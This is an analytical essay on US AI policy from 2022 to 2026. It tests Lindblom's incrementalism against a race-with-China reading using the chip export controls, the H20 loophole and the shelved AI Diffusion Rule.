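# Muddling through or racing for dominance: what AI policy from 2023 to 2026 shows

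## The two readings and how to test them

Since October 2022, the United States government has made many decisions about artificial intelligence (AI). It restricted sales of advanced chips to China, tightened the restrictions, and later allowed some sales again. It published a rule on chip exports to nearly every other country and then declined to enforce it. It required safety reports from AI developers under President Joe Biden and dropped the requirement under President Donald Trump.

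Observers disagree about what, if anything, connects these decisions. Some see officials improvising from one problem to the next without a direction, which they often call "muddling through". The phrase comes from the American political economist Charles Lindblom, who did not intend it as an insult. Others see an implicit strategy, an aim that can be inferred from the pattern of decisions whether or not any document states it. In their view, the race reading, the aim is to keep or win the lead over China in AI.

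### Lindblom's two ways of making policy

Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, described two ways an administrator could set policy on inflation. The first is to list every value at stake in order of importance, including full employment, reasonable business profit, the protection of small savings and the prevention of a stock market crash. The administrator then works out how much of one value is worth how much of another and lists every possible policy, from abolishing all markets to abolishing all public controls. The administrator compares these policies using price theory and picks the one that yields the most value overall. The second way is to start with a simple goal such as level prices, let a few other goals such as full employment complicate it, and disregard the rest for the time being.

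Lindblom called the exhaustive procedure the root method and the modest one the branch method, or "successive limited comparisons". According to *Muddling Through*, a University of Utah teaching page that compares the two, officials who follow the root method fix their ends before they look for means, and they judge a policy good if it is the best means to those ends. Officials who follow the branch method choose ends and means together. They usually judge a policy good if people agree on it, even if those people would not agree on its purpose. They also leave some possible outcomes, options and affected values out of their analysis. Traffic congestion, the example in Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*, shows why ends and means are hard to separate. A city can build highways or mass transit to reduce congestion, but many of the people involved already see each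 of those as a goal in its own right.

Lindblom thought that officials work this way in practice, and he defended them for it. Nobody understands society well enough to foresee what a large change will do, but an official who makes small changes can watch the results and correct a mistake before it grows. Lindblom argued that officials can leave out important values because nearly every value has a watchdog, some agency or group that will protest when they neglect it. *Lindblom's lament* (Atkinson, 2011) describes how he later built this idea into a theory of "partisan mutual adjustment". Each participant pursues its own goals while adapting to existing policy and to what it expects the others to do, and policies come to fit together without a central designer, roughly as prices coordinate a market. If Lindblom is right, a government with no agreed goal may still act sensibly, partly through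 quarrels between its agencies.

Yehezkel Dror in 1964 and Amitai Etzioni in 1967 worried that Lindblom was endorsing conservative, piecemeal government, as Pal (2011) recounts in *Assessing incrementalism*. Ian Lustick's 1980 objection bears more directly on chips. In Atkinson's summary of it, small steps work when the things that officials must watch change smoothly, but work badly where there are thresholds or sharp breaks, or where officials cannot cut a decision into manageable pieces. Washington can revise the performance limit in an export rule every year, but it cannot call back processors that a company has already delivered. Pal more generally doubts Lindblom's assumption that governments can readily undo a small step, citing theories of path dependence, in which early choices close off later ones.

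Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judged that Lindblom's attack on the root method has aged well, since the evidence on the limits of individual reasoning and the effects of conflicting preferences has grown stronger. The branch method has almost vanished from the public administration literature as a complete strategy, though its parts, such as searching close to the present position and adapting repeatedly, thrive in computer science and operations research. That makes it a shaky general theory of how governments behave, but it remains useful as a standard for what orderly improvisation by officials would look like.

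### Drift, and the critics who see it

In a passage that Pal quotes, Lindblom conceded that practical decision-makers sometimes follow neither theory nor successive comparisons, "nor any other systematic method". The result is drift, a run of decisions with no consistent direction. Atkinson denies that incrementalism implies drift. The two differ because incremental decisions are linked. An official who muddles through in Lindblom's sense compares the new step with the last one and can name the fault it corrects.

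Critics of recent American AI policy mostly describe it as drift. The Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development*, by the economist Scott Wallsten, makes the fullest case. Wallsten wrote it in 2026, a week after the White House sent Congress four pages of recommendations on AI law. The recommendations covered uses of AI, including fraud and the protection of children, and left its development to the market. Wallsten argues that the administration would at least have had a coherent strategy if it had stuck to that position, but it kept intervening in development by other routes. It restricted chip exports, then partly reversed itself and arranged to share in the revenue. It renamed the AI Safety Institute, a federal body for evaluating advanced models, and turned it away from safety. It designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after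 the company refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Different officials made these choices under different pressures, and Wallsten calls them "a series of ad hoc responses to immediate pressures".

Wallsten's evidence is that no framework connects the decisions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it fits orderly muddling and an unstated aim as well as drift. Lindblom would not have expected to find a framework behind muddling, and an implicit strategy does not need a published one.

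Kevin Wolf's testimony is harder to set aside. Wolf, now a lawyer at Akin Gump, once ran export administration at the Commerce Department. In Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing*, he says of the Trump administration's chip policy, "I have no idea what their objective is." He points out that the White House's specialists on AI, chips and chipmaking tools left early in 2025, and that the speeches, conferences and government outreach that usually accompany rulemaking have stopped. An export lawyer has professional reasons to value predictability, so his criticism should be discounted somewhat. Still, if officials were carrying out a strategy, a former head of export administration should be able to guess at it.

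Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, makes the case from a single reversal in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). The administration had proposed a light-touch national framework. Companies then released models such as Claude Mythos and ChatGPT-5.5-Cyber, which find exploitable flaws in software quickly and cheaply. A couple of months after the proposal, some of the administration's officials wanted to regulate AI the way the government regulates drugs. Londono concludes that an administration that reacts this way to every advance never had much of a policy. One reversal is too little to support that conclusion, because a careful incrementalist would also revise a rule after learning that a cheap tool can break into computer systems. Whether the episode counts as drift depends on what officials did with the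 news, and on whether their next step corrected a fault in the last.

### Why chips matter, and how an export licence works

Much of the dispute concerns computer chips, because companies train and run advanced AI models on large numbers of specialised processors. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council from 2022 to 2024, told Tom's Hardware that the main goal of the rules on worldwide chip exports was to keep as much AI computing as possible in data centres that the United States trusts. Chips are the physical bottleneck, and the American company Nvidia dominates the supply, with 81% of data-centre chip revenue by the research firm IDC's count.

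Hardware is also easier to withhold than ideas. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out that knowledge about AI spreads to rivals through published papers, access to finished models and the hiring of researchers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. In advanced lithography, the printing of circuits onto chips, leaders have instead stayed ahead for decades, because their advantage lies in factories, capital and manufacturing skill that outsiders cannot copy from a paper.

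The legal instrument is the export control, a requirement to obtain a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and handles applications. A company that wants to sell a chip abroad first checks whether the chip is on the control list. For AI processors, this depends largely on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power for which the rules set a threshold. The company then checks whether the destination, buyer or intended use requires a licence. If so, it applies to BIS, naming the goods, quantity, customer and purpose. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and the government approves the sale, with or without conditions, or refuses it.

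The rules also set how officials review licence applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse a licence unless there is a special reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits. A government can therefore open or close a market without passing a law, by moving the threshold, changing the licensing policy, or processing applications quickly or slowly. It can also leave a rule in force and ignore it, as Wolf says the Trump administration did with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden-era rule of January 2025 on worldwide chip exports. Anyone classifying chip decisions has to look at practice as well as the text in the Federal Register.

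### The race reading and its two versions

The first evidence for the race reading is what politicians have said. The White House opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Arbel and Tokson collect similar statements from Vice President J. D. Vance, who feared dependence on Chinese-mediated AI, and from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said of military AI that "speed wins". The Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer have both warned against losing to China. Arbel and Tokson argue that the idea of a race is central to the administration's turn to deregulation.

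In *AI's Great Power Paradox*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Yale researcher Emmie Hine extends the dominance reading back to the Biden administration. Biden's government published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, and Trump's discarded its emphasis on equity. But Hine argues that Biden's policy was founded on countering China's influence, above all through export controls, and that Trump's talk of victory in the AI race continues it, so she finds more continuity than people often assume. Her article also describes a case that fits this reading less well. Shortly before the Action Plan appeared, Washington let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China as part of a trade deal in which Beijing eased its restrictions on rare earths. Hine explains this by mutual dependence, since China processes about 90%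 of the world's rare earths and American industry needs them. That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, Washington put its supply of rare earths ahead of the race.

Hine and the critics of drift, Wolf and Londono, are partly discussing different things. She compares the stated purposes of two presidents, while they complain about reversals within one presidency. All of them could be right if the aim persisted but nobody turned it into a plan. An aim is a strategy only when it governs choices, including those that require sacrifices, and speeches are weak evidence of that. People can invoke the race with China to support whatever they already want, as did lobbyists who wanted Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years.

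It is also unclear what winning would mean. The space race had an end point on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has none, since rivals soon copy each advance, and that the only lasting military victory would be to disable the competitor for good. If they are right, "they are trying to win" predicts very little until someone specifies what kind of lead is being sought. Supporters of the race reading have given two answers.

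In the denial version, the United States wins by keeping advanced chips and models from China. Its lead is in capability, and every processor that reaches a Chinese data centre shrinks it. This version depends on McGuire's claim that buyers who cannot get American AI chips have no Chinese alternative. If that is also true inside China, each refused sale deprives China of the computing power those chips would have provided.

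In the market-share version, the United States wins by making the world, including China, depend on American technology. The Action Plan says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. Alexander Capri, who teaches business at the National University of Singapore, told Tom's Hardware that overly tight limits risk "kneecapping American companies" just as Chinese firms catch up, so Washington tries to make itself indispensable. On this view, when the United States blocks a sale, the buyer goes to a Chinese manufacturer, which uses the money to develop a better chip.

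So the versions differ on the factual question of how soon and how well Chinese chipmakers can replace what Nvidia withholds. An official who believes in denial would refuse to license a powerful chip for sale to China, while one who believes in market share would approve it. The two officials would agree on much else, including selling to allies, building data centres quickly and regulating American developers lightly, so deregulation at home is not evidence of which version an administration holds.

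Capri thinks Washington wants both containment and dependence. A policy can pursue both consistently, for instance by withholding the best chips and selling older ones. But it needs a line between what is withheld and what is sold, and if officials move that line whenever a sale becomes attractive, the two aims don't explain the policy.

### How each reading can explain too much

If a reader moves freely between the versions of the race reading, no sequence of decisions could count against it. When Washington bans a chip, the reader can say the aim is to deny China computing power, and when Washington licenses the same chip a few months later, that the aim is to keep Chinese customers dependent on Nvidia. If officials then delay the licences, the reader can go back to the first explanation.

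Muddling through has the same weakness. Its defender can treat a tightening as a small step, a loosening as a correction and a standstill as caution. Something like this happened in the scholarly literature, where, according to Atkinson, incrementalism became a catchall term for slow and uneven change. Critics who see drift can also cheat, by counting every reversal as evidence for it. Officials who ban a chip they had permitted, after discovering that it is more powerful than they thought, are changing the rule to serve the same aim. When a newly elected president reverses a policy they disagreed with, the election explains the change, so it isn't evidence of drift either.

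### Five tests

Each reading is useful only if it rules out some outcomes. The table shows what we should expect under each on five questions about any given decision. Lindblom's method and drift have separate columns because the same record could refute one and support the other.

| Test | Race: denial version | Race: market-share version | Muddling through as a method | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
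| Do successive decisions point the same way? | Yes, towards less Chinese access to chips and models | Yes, towards wider sales, China included | For a while; turns follow trouble with the previous step | No; turns follow no lesson from the previous step |
| How large are the steps? | As large as the threat to the lead requires | As large as the market at risk requires | Small departures from the rule in force | Any size |
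| What gives way when the lead conflicts with revenue, trade or domestic politics? | Revenue, trade and domestic politics | Fees, trade bargains and political objections that would shrink American sales | A little of each, on terms the parties can accept | Whatever has the weakest backing that week |
| Do agencies act together? | Yes, to withhold | Yes, to sell | They quarrel, then adjust to one another | They contradict one another and nobody reconciles them |
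| What triggered the decision? | An earlier plan, or news of Chinese progress | An earlier plan, or news of Chinese firms winning customers | A fault that officials found in existing policy | An outside event with no bearing on an earlier aim |

The direction of policy is the easiest of these to observe and also the easiest to misread. Tightening counts for the denial version and against the market-share version, so anyone who judges that policy was consistent has to say which version they mean. Changes of direction within one administration also deserve more weight than changes between two.

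The test of size compares each new rule with the one in force the day before, on how many countries and which chips it covers and how many units it allows. Lindblom defined incremental change more loosely than his reputation suggests. In 1953 he and Robert Dahl counted larger changes as incremental too, provided that officials knew about as much about their consequences as about those of the existing policy. A rule that reorganises chip sales to most of the world would hardly qualify, since nobody has experience with one.

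Large steps do not prove a strategy either. Pal lists conditions under which officials are as likely to take a big gamble as a small step: they know little, they want to look decisive, they see the problem as one of a whole system, the risks are hard to assess, and few institutions stand in their way. The last condition is important for export rules. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued, in work that Atkinson reviews, that countries with many veto players (people or bodies whose consent a change requires) make only incremental changes. An American statute has to get past many more veto players than an export rule, which the executive branch can write and withdraw alone. We would expect big, abrupt moves on chips from either a determined strategist or an administration with no strategy, so such moves are evidence only against Lindblom's method.

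The question of what gives way deserves the most weight, because it shows which goals officials will sacrifice for others. It works only where the goals really conflict. Refusing a profitable sale reveals a lot about motive, but relaxing the rules on American AI companies reveals little, since it both pleases the companies and suits a race. The market-share version of the race reading is harder to test, because revenue and market share usually rise together. They conflict when the government takes a cut of each sale, as in the revenue-sharing arrangements that Wallsten mentions. The cut brings in money, but it either raises the price of American chips or leaves the seller with less to reinvest, and a government focused on market share would not want that. Deal-making and industry influence, the main rival explanations, also predict that the lead will give way, so evidence against the race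 reading on this test would not by itself support muddling through.

Lindblom expected agencies to disagree and thought it useful, so we can't learn much from disagreement alone. We need to know what the agencies did next, for example whether the Commerce Department changed its rule after the Defense Department objected, or whether each carried on and left companies to guess. McGuire, who wants firm control of chips, calls the Trump administration's policy on worldwide chip exports "contradictory". That would be evidence of drift if the contradiction lasted, and of mutual adjustment if officials worked it out.

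Triggers need careful interpretation because almost every decision follows some event. Tighter controls after a Chinese breakthrough are a response to an event, but they are also exactly what the denial version predicts. The release of an American model that can break into computer systems has no direct connection with China, so any new rules it leads to don't support the race reading unless officials had already said they would restrict such models to protect the lead.

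That last condition applies to all five tests. Predictions have to come from documents dated before the decision, such as speeches, published plans, the explanatory text of earlier rules, or the earlier decisions themselves. A rationale that officials first offer afterwards may be sincere, but they could have fitted it to the result. For example, shortly before it published the Action Plan, Washington announced that sales of the H20 chip to China would resume. The plan's sentence about the largest AI ecosystem seems to explain that decision, but crediting the market-share version with predicting it would require an older document that makes the same argument.

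The rule is hardest for the race reading to meet when the government explains little, as Wolf says is the case with the second Trump administration's chip policy. The rule still allows for an unstated strategy. A reader can infer an aim from three or four earlier decisions, write down what it implies for the next one, and check whether the next decision matches. Capri's mixture of containment and dependence can be tested the same way, as long as its supporters specify in advance which chips Washington will sell to China and which it will withhold.

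## Chip controls on China, October 2022 to December 2024

The Biden administration's chip controls suit these tests well because a senior official stated their aim before the Commerce Department published the first rule. On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan told a technology conference that the United States had long used a "sliding scale", aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said this was no longer enough for advanced logic and memory chips, where the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

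Under a sliding-scale policy, officials raise the performance limit as American chips improve, so China can always buy chips that are a few years old. Officials who want the largest possible lead keep the limit fixed or lower it, so the gap between the best American chip and the best one China is allowed to buy widens with each new product. Sullivan's speech therefore implies that BIS would not raise its limits in later rules.

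Sullivan's speech is weaker evidence about the first rule, because he was partly announcing a decision that others were already carrying out. In late August, the government had sent Nvidia and its rival AMD notices restricting sales of certain chips to China, according to *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

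Officials presented the speech as a strategy. At a Brookings (2022) event two weeks later, the moderator said it was not always clear how to connect the administration's many technology measures. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council answered by pointing to the speech and its four pillars: investing in research, attracting talent, protecting American technology and working with allies. In October, Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler (2022) repeated Sullivan's phrase to exporters and said that BIS was seeking such a lead with its new rule.

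Sullivan's other well-known phrase, "small yard, high fence", describes a method of restricting few technologies, but strictly. He used it in April 2023 in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023). A small yard implies a limit to what the government will restrict, which is hard to reconcile with the open-ended goal of "as large as possible". BIS expanded the restrictions with each new rule.

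### October 2022: a limit with two conditions

Before October 2022, American controls on chips for China depended mostly on who was buying and why. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept a list of named organisations, including four that it added in 2015 over supercomputers it linked to nuclear weapons work. Americans who helped foreign weapons programmes generally needed a licence only if they knew what they were contributing to. A rule about military buyers has little effect if sellers cannot tell them from civilian ones, and in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS argued that China had made the existing approach unworkable through "military-civil fusion", its policy of removing the barriers between civilian research and the armed forces.

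BIS closed that gap by controlling the chip itself for all buyers in China. Exporters needed a licence for any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing performance of at least 4,800, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial. It also restricted chipmaking equipment, parts for Chinese supercomputers, and American citizens' work for advanced Chinese chip factories. Because factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's processors, BIS used a foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools.

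Kendler told exporters that the controls covered only the most advanced chips and supercomputers of the time, which made them easy to design around. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, scored 4,992 on the first measure and exactly 600 on the second, connection speed. Nvidia had to lower only one of these numbers to avoid the controls, and it chose connection speed. Its replacement for the Chinese market, the A800, communicated at 400 gigabytes per second, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*, and kept the A100's processing speed. Nvidia adapted the newer and much faster H100 in the same way to make the H800.

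BIS had reason to think the connection between chips mattered, because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, and a slow link leaves processors idle. But a year later BIS concluded that chips just outside its rule, despite their slower connections, could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it had restricted.

### October 2023: three repairs

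In its second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the connection speed from the definition of a restricted chip, so processing power alone was now enough to require a licence. This ended legal sales of the A800 and H800. (Officials seem to have been hurried. They told one commenter that they had kept the connection test, but the new definition contains none.)

As a second fix, BIS added a measure called performance density to address buyers who might combine many weaker chips. It is a chip's processing power per square millimetre of advanced logic silicon. Without it, a manufacturer could have split one restricted processor into several small ones and sold them together.

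The third repair was aimed at Chinese companies that had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries and used restricted chips in data centres outside China. BIS extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, generally with a presumption of approval, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. BIS did not stop Chinese customers from renting computing power over the internet, and only asked cloud providers to comment on possible rules.

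BIS had received 43 responsive comments on the 2022 rule. Several exporters complained that they could not tell what counted as an "operation", so BIS worked with an industry advisory committee on a clearer measure, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that a chip can perform at its theoretical peak. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2, so the score can be calculated by multiplying the operations per second on the datasheet by the bit length. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of their scores. If it works at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

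BIS set up two tiers for data-centre chips. Upper-tier chips, which needed a licence, had either a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Lower-tier chips had either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. An exporter could ship a lower-tier chip to China without a licence after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days, if the government did not object.

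### The H100 and the H20

NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for the most powerful version of the H100. That number assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data, and BIS does not count the resulting speedup. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a guide to the chips in its computing cluster, explains that the values are half as large without sparsity. The H100's TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The 8-bit figures give the same TPP because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

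The H100's total processing performance is 3.3 times the 4,800 limit. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the H100 at almost ten times the threshold. That ratio matches the 1,600 limit for dense chips, which the H100 also exceeds.

Nvidia designed the H20 to avoid both tiers. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* lists 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits. At either precision the TPP is 2,368, which is 32 below the level where the lower tier begins for chips of moderate density (2,400). Because this exceeds 1,600, Nvidia also had to keep the density below 3.2. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) lists a density of 2.9 for the H20 and 19.4 for the H100.

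| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second at 16 bits, without sparsity | 989.5 | 148 |
| Total processing performance | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Connection to other chips, gigabytes per second | 900 | 900 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 4.0 |

Dividing TPP by performance density gives an area of about 816 square millimetres for both the H20 and the H100. Most of the H20's computing capacity is unused, which helps keep it legal to export, because a smaller chip with the same TPP would have had a higher density and fallen under the rule.

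The bottom half of the table shows what BIS had stopped measuring or never measured. With the connection test gone, Nvidia gave the H20 a link more than twice as fast as the A800's. The H20 also has more memory than the H100 and faster access to it. When generating text, a chip usually spends more time fetching a model's parameters from memory than calculating with them, so the H20 can generate text well despite having 15% of the H100's processing power. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, put the H20 over 20% ahead of the H100 at running language models. When they published on 9 November 2023, eight days before the rule's general effective date, Nvidia already had samples.

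### December 2024: memory and chipmaking tools

In April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) made small corrections to the controls. One split the exemption for lower-tier chips into one for exports that required advance notice and one for exports that did not.

The next large rule, in December, dealt mainly with what China could build for itself. Patel and colleagues reported in 2023 that several large Chinese cloud companies were already buying an alternative to Nvidia's weakened chips. This was Huawei's Ascend 910B, made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which they placed somewhere between the A100 and the H100 in performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) describes how Beijing had responded to the earlier controls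 on chipmaking equipment by funding domestic toolmakers and building factories to serve as alternate suppliers.

BIS restricted more types of equipment. It also claimed jurisdiction over certain tools that foreign companies made with American technology, or that contained chips made with it. In a companion rule, it named Chinese factories and toolmakers that would face tighter restrictions. Exporters had asked for such a list because they often couldn't tell which plants made advanced chips.

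It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor. The earlier rules limited processors but not this memory when sold separately, so a Chinese company could make its own processor and buy the memory abroad. IFP later named shortages of memory stacks and advanced processor dies as the two main limits on Chinese production of AI chips.

The December rule did not restrict the H20. BIS kept its TPP thresholds and did not limit the memory bandwidth of finished processors, so Nvidia could still sell the chip in China more than a year after analysts had published its advantages. Later administrations made separate decisions about the H20 and the more powerful H200.

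### A fixed aim and improvised means

The chip controls are difficult to explain as drift. One administration wrote all three main rules, and each reduced Chinese access. BIS kept the 4,800 limit in 2023 and 2024 even as Nvidia's best chips moved far beyond it, as Sullivan's speech had implied BIS would. Outsiders could also see where policy was going. Patel and colleagues included bans on the A800 and H800 in their forecast of Nvidia's sales many months before BIS imposed them.

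It also counts heavily against the market-share version of the race reading. Commenters made that version's central argument to BIS: American companies would lose sales and Chinese suppliers would fill the gap. Officials conceded that the rules might give Chinese suppliers an opening, and said they had targeted products that China needed but did not make. BIS expanded the restrictions in 2024, when China was making more of these products itself.

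The 2022 rule was too large a change, and its consequences too uncertain, to fit Lindblom's method. It extended controls from named buyers to an entire country, and BIS admitted that it expected some unintended effects, which was why it asked for comments after the rule had taken effect. The later rules fit much better. In 2023 officials looked at how Nvidia and Chinese buyers had responded to the existing rule, found specific faults and corrected them. Exporters used their comments to defend clear rules and civilian trade while BIS concentrated on security, much as Lindblom thought watchdogs would.

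When keeping the US lead conflicted with revenue, officials chose the lead for the most advanced chips. BIS refused to delay the 2022 rule by six months because Chinese buyers would have used the time to stockpile equipment and parts. Officials' priorities are less clear for less advanced chips. They said they wanted to limit the effect on trade, and the H20 remained on sale. They may have thought it harmless, since they had designed the thresholds around training models rather than running them. That reasoning was weaker by late 2024, because OpenAI's o1 and similar reasoning models do much of their computing while they answer. Officials determined to keep the largest possible lead should have restricted the H20 by then.

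The agencies' behavior is less informative, because the published record would not show disagreements during drafting. It does show cooperation, since the White House set out the aim and the Commerce Department cited it when writing the rules. The rules had different triggers. The 2023 rule followed faults in the existing policy, as Lindblom would expect, while the 2024 rule followed Chinese progress, as the denial version predicts.

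This looks like a strategy that officials carried out by muddling through. It differs from Lindblom's account in one respect, because the end stayed fixed while BIS adjusted the means. BIS could hardly have avoided those adjustments. It could not work out from the goal "as large as possible" whether the limit should be 4,800 or 2,400, and it could not know which feature of a chip Nvidia would change until Nvidia changed it.

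The method had a drawback, as Ian Lustick's objection to Lindblom would suggest. Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800 for about a year, and they kept those chips after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) corrected the rule. A broader 2022 limit based on processing power alone would have prevented this, but it would also have restricted more ordinary trade when officials were promising a "small yard" of restricted technologies. In January 2025, BIS extended its controls to nearly every country with the AI Diffusion Rule.

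### Military power or AI dominance?

The officials who wrote the controls described their purpose differently. When a commenter objected that the 2022 rule contradicted American support for free trade, BIS replied that it had acted to protect national security, not American industry. Its rules refer to military planning, electronic warfare, the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. If that account is right, the United States sought a lead in chips only as a means of keeping China's armed forces behind, and it would be inaccurate to call the policy a race for AI dominance.

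The exemptions give this account some support, because a government seeking dominance over the whole Chinese technology industry would have had little reason to make them. In 2023 BIS excluded chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres, which spared most gaming hardware. It also said it had never intended to cover telecommunications equipment.

One commenter pointed out that China's military systems mostly use older chips that China makes itself. BIS accepted that this might be true of certain weapons, but answered that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons design need advanced ones. However, the 2022 rule already had a separate control on supercomputers. The limit on individual chips reached much further, to any Chinese company that wanted to train a large model. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also directs BIS to restrict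 goods that could strengthen threatening military programmes, so BIS would have had reason to use military language even if its officials cared just as much about AI leadership.

The two aims lead to nearly the same rules for chip sales, because BIS believed that military-civil fusion made it impossible to separate civilian buyers from military ones. The denial version's predictions therefore hold here even if the motive was entirely military. But if a Chinese buyer could prove that its use was civilian, someone worried only about China's armed forces could have approved the sale, while someone who wanted the largest possible lead in AI would have refused it. BIS created no general exception for such buyers. That fits the aim of a larger lead slightly better, although officials who doubted that any proof could be reliable would have done the same.

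## The rule on chip exports to the rest of the world

By the end of 2024, Chinese companies could not legally buy Nvidia's best processors, but a company in Malaysia or Brazil could buy as many as it could afford. The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this loophole in the export controls with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

BIS published this rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before Donald Trump took office. The government never enforced it. In May 2025 the new administration promised to replace it, and the replacement took eighteen months.

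### A licence for every country

The rule required a licence to send an advanced AI chip to any buyer in any country, with exceptions that divided the world into three groups. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips for use in those countries with few restrictions. BIS continued to refuse licences for Macau and for countries under an American arms embargo (Country Group D:5), including China and Russia. Buyers everywhere else, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, could buy limited amounts.

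BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP) rather than number of chips, so a faster chip used up more of the allowance. A buyer in the middle group could import 26.9 million TPP a year without an individual licence, or about 1,700 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. Larger orders counted against a national allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. These limits would probably never have affected a university, but a company building a cluster to train a leading model would have reached them quickly.

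Trusted operators could become "validated end users". A company from the United States or an allied country could get a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world, but had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power within the allied group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company from the middle group could apply for authorisation for particular sites, with a ceiling that rose to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in each country by the end of 2027. Both kinds of operator had to meet security standards, which were to apply from January 2026 according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*.

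The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. BIS required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights.

BIS based these provisions on the theory that if the best models come from the largest clusters, the United States can use its control over chips to influence where companies train those models. Developers had increased the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade, and BIS expected far bigger clusters by 2030. But it did not want every cluster in the United States, because it thought American developers might need some abroad to serve foreign customers and that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss. It therefore offered chips in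 exchange for security and limits on quantity.

The rule fit the denial version of the race reading in its treatment of China, but for most other countries it was closer to rationing. The rationing depended on McGuire's claim that these countries had no Chinese alternative. Relying on that claim was reasonable in 2025, when Chinese manufacturers were short of memory and processor dies. It was less safe over a longer period, because a government planning data centres for the 2030s might respond to a quota by looking for a second supplier.

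### May 2025: shelved, but still on the books

BIS had given companies until 15 May 2025 to comply, which left the decision on enforcement to Trump's officials. On 13 May they announced that they would not enforce the rule and would write another. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, industry and American allies had been protesting against the rule. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation and reduced dozens of countries to second-tier status.

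Trump was travelling in the Gulf that week. Nvidia and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, announced a plan to install several hundred thousand processors over five years, starting with 18,000. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, about a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

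That is ten times as many chips in one year as the national allocation would have permitted in three, and the allocation was counted in H100s, which are less powerful than the new chips. But the Diffusion Rule would not necessarily have blocked the deal, because chips for validated American operators did not count against the allocation, and G42 could have applied for validated status too. The main difference was that Biden's officials set the terms in advance for every country, while Trump's negotiated them with one government at a time and asked for investment in American data centres in return.

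Exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates after the rule was shelved, because the October 2023 rule already required one. The administration did not approve the first large shipments for G42 and Humain until November 2025. Each company was allowed the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors.

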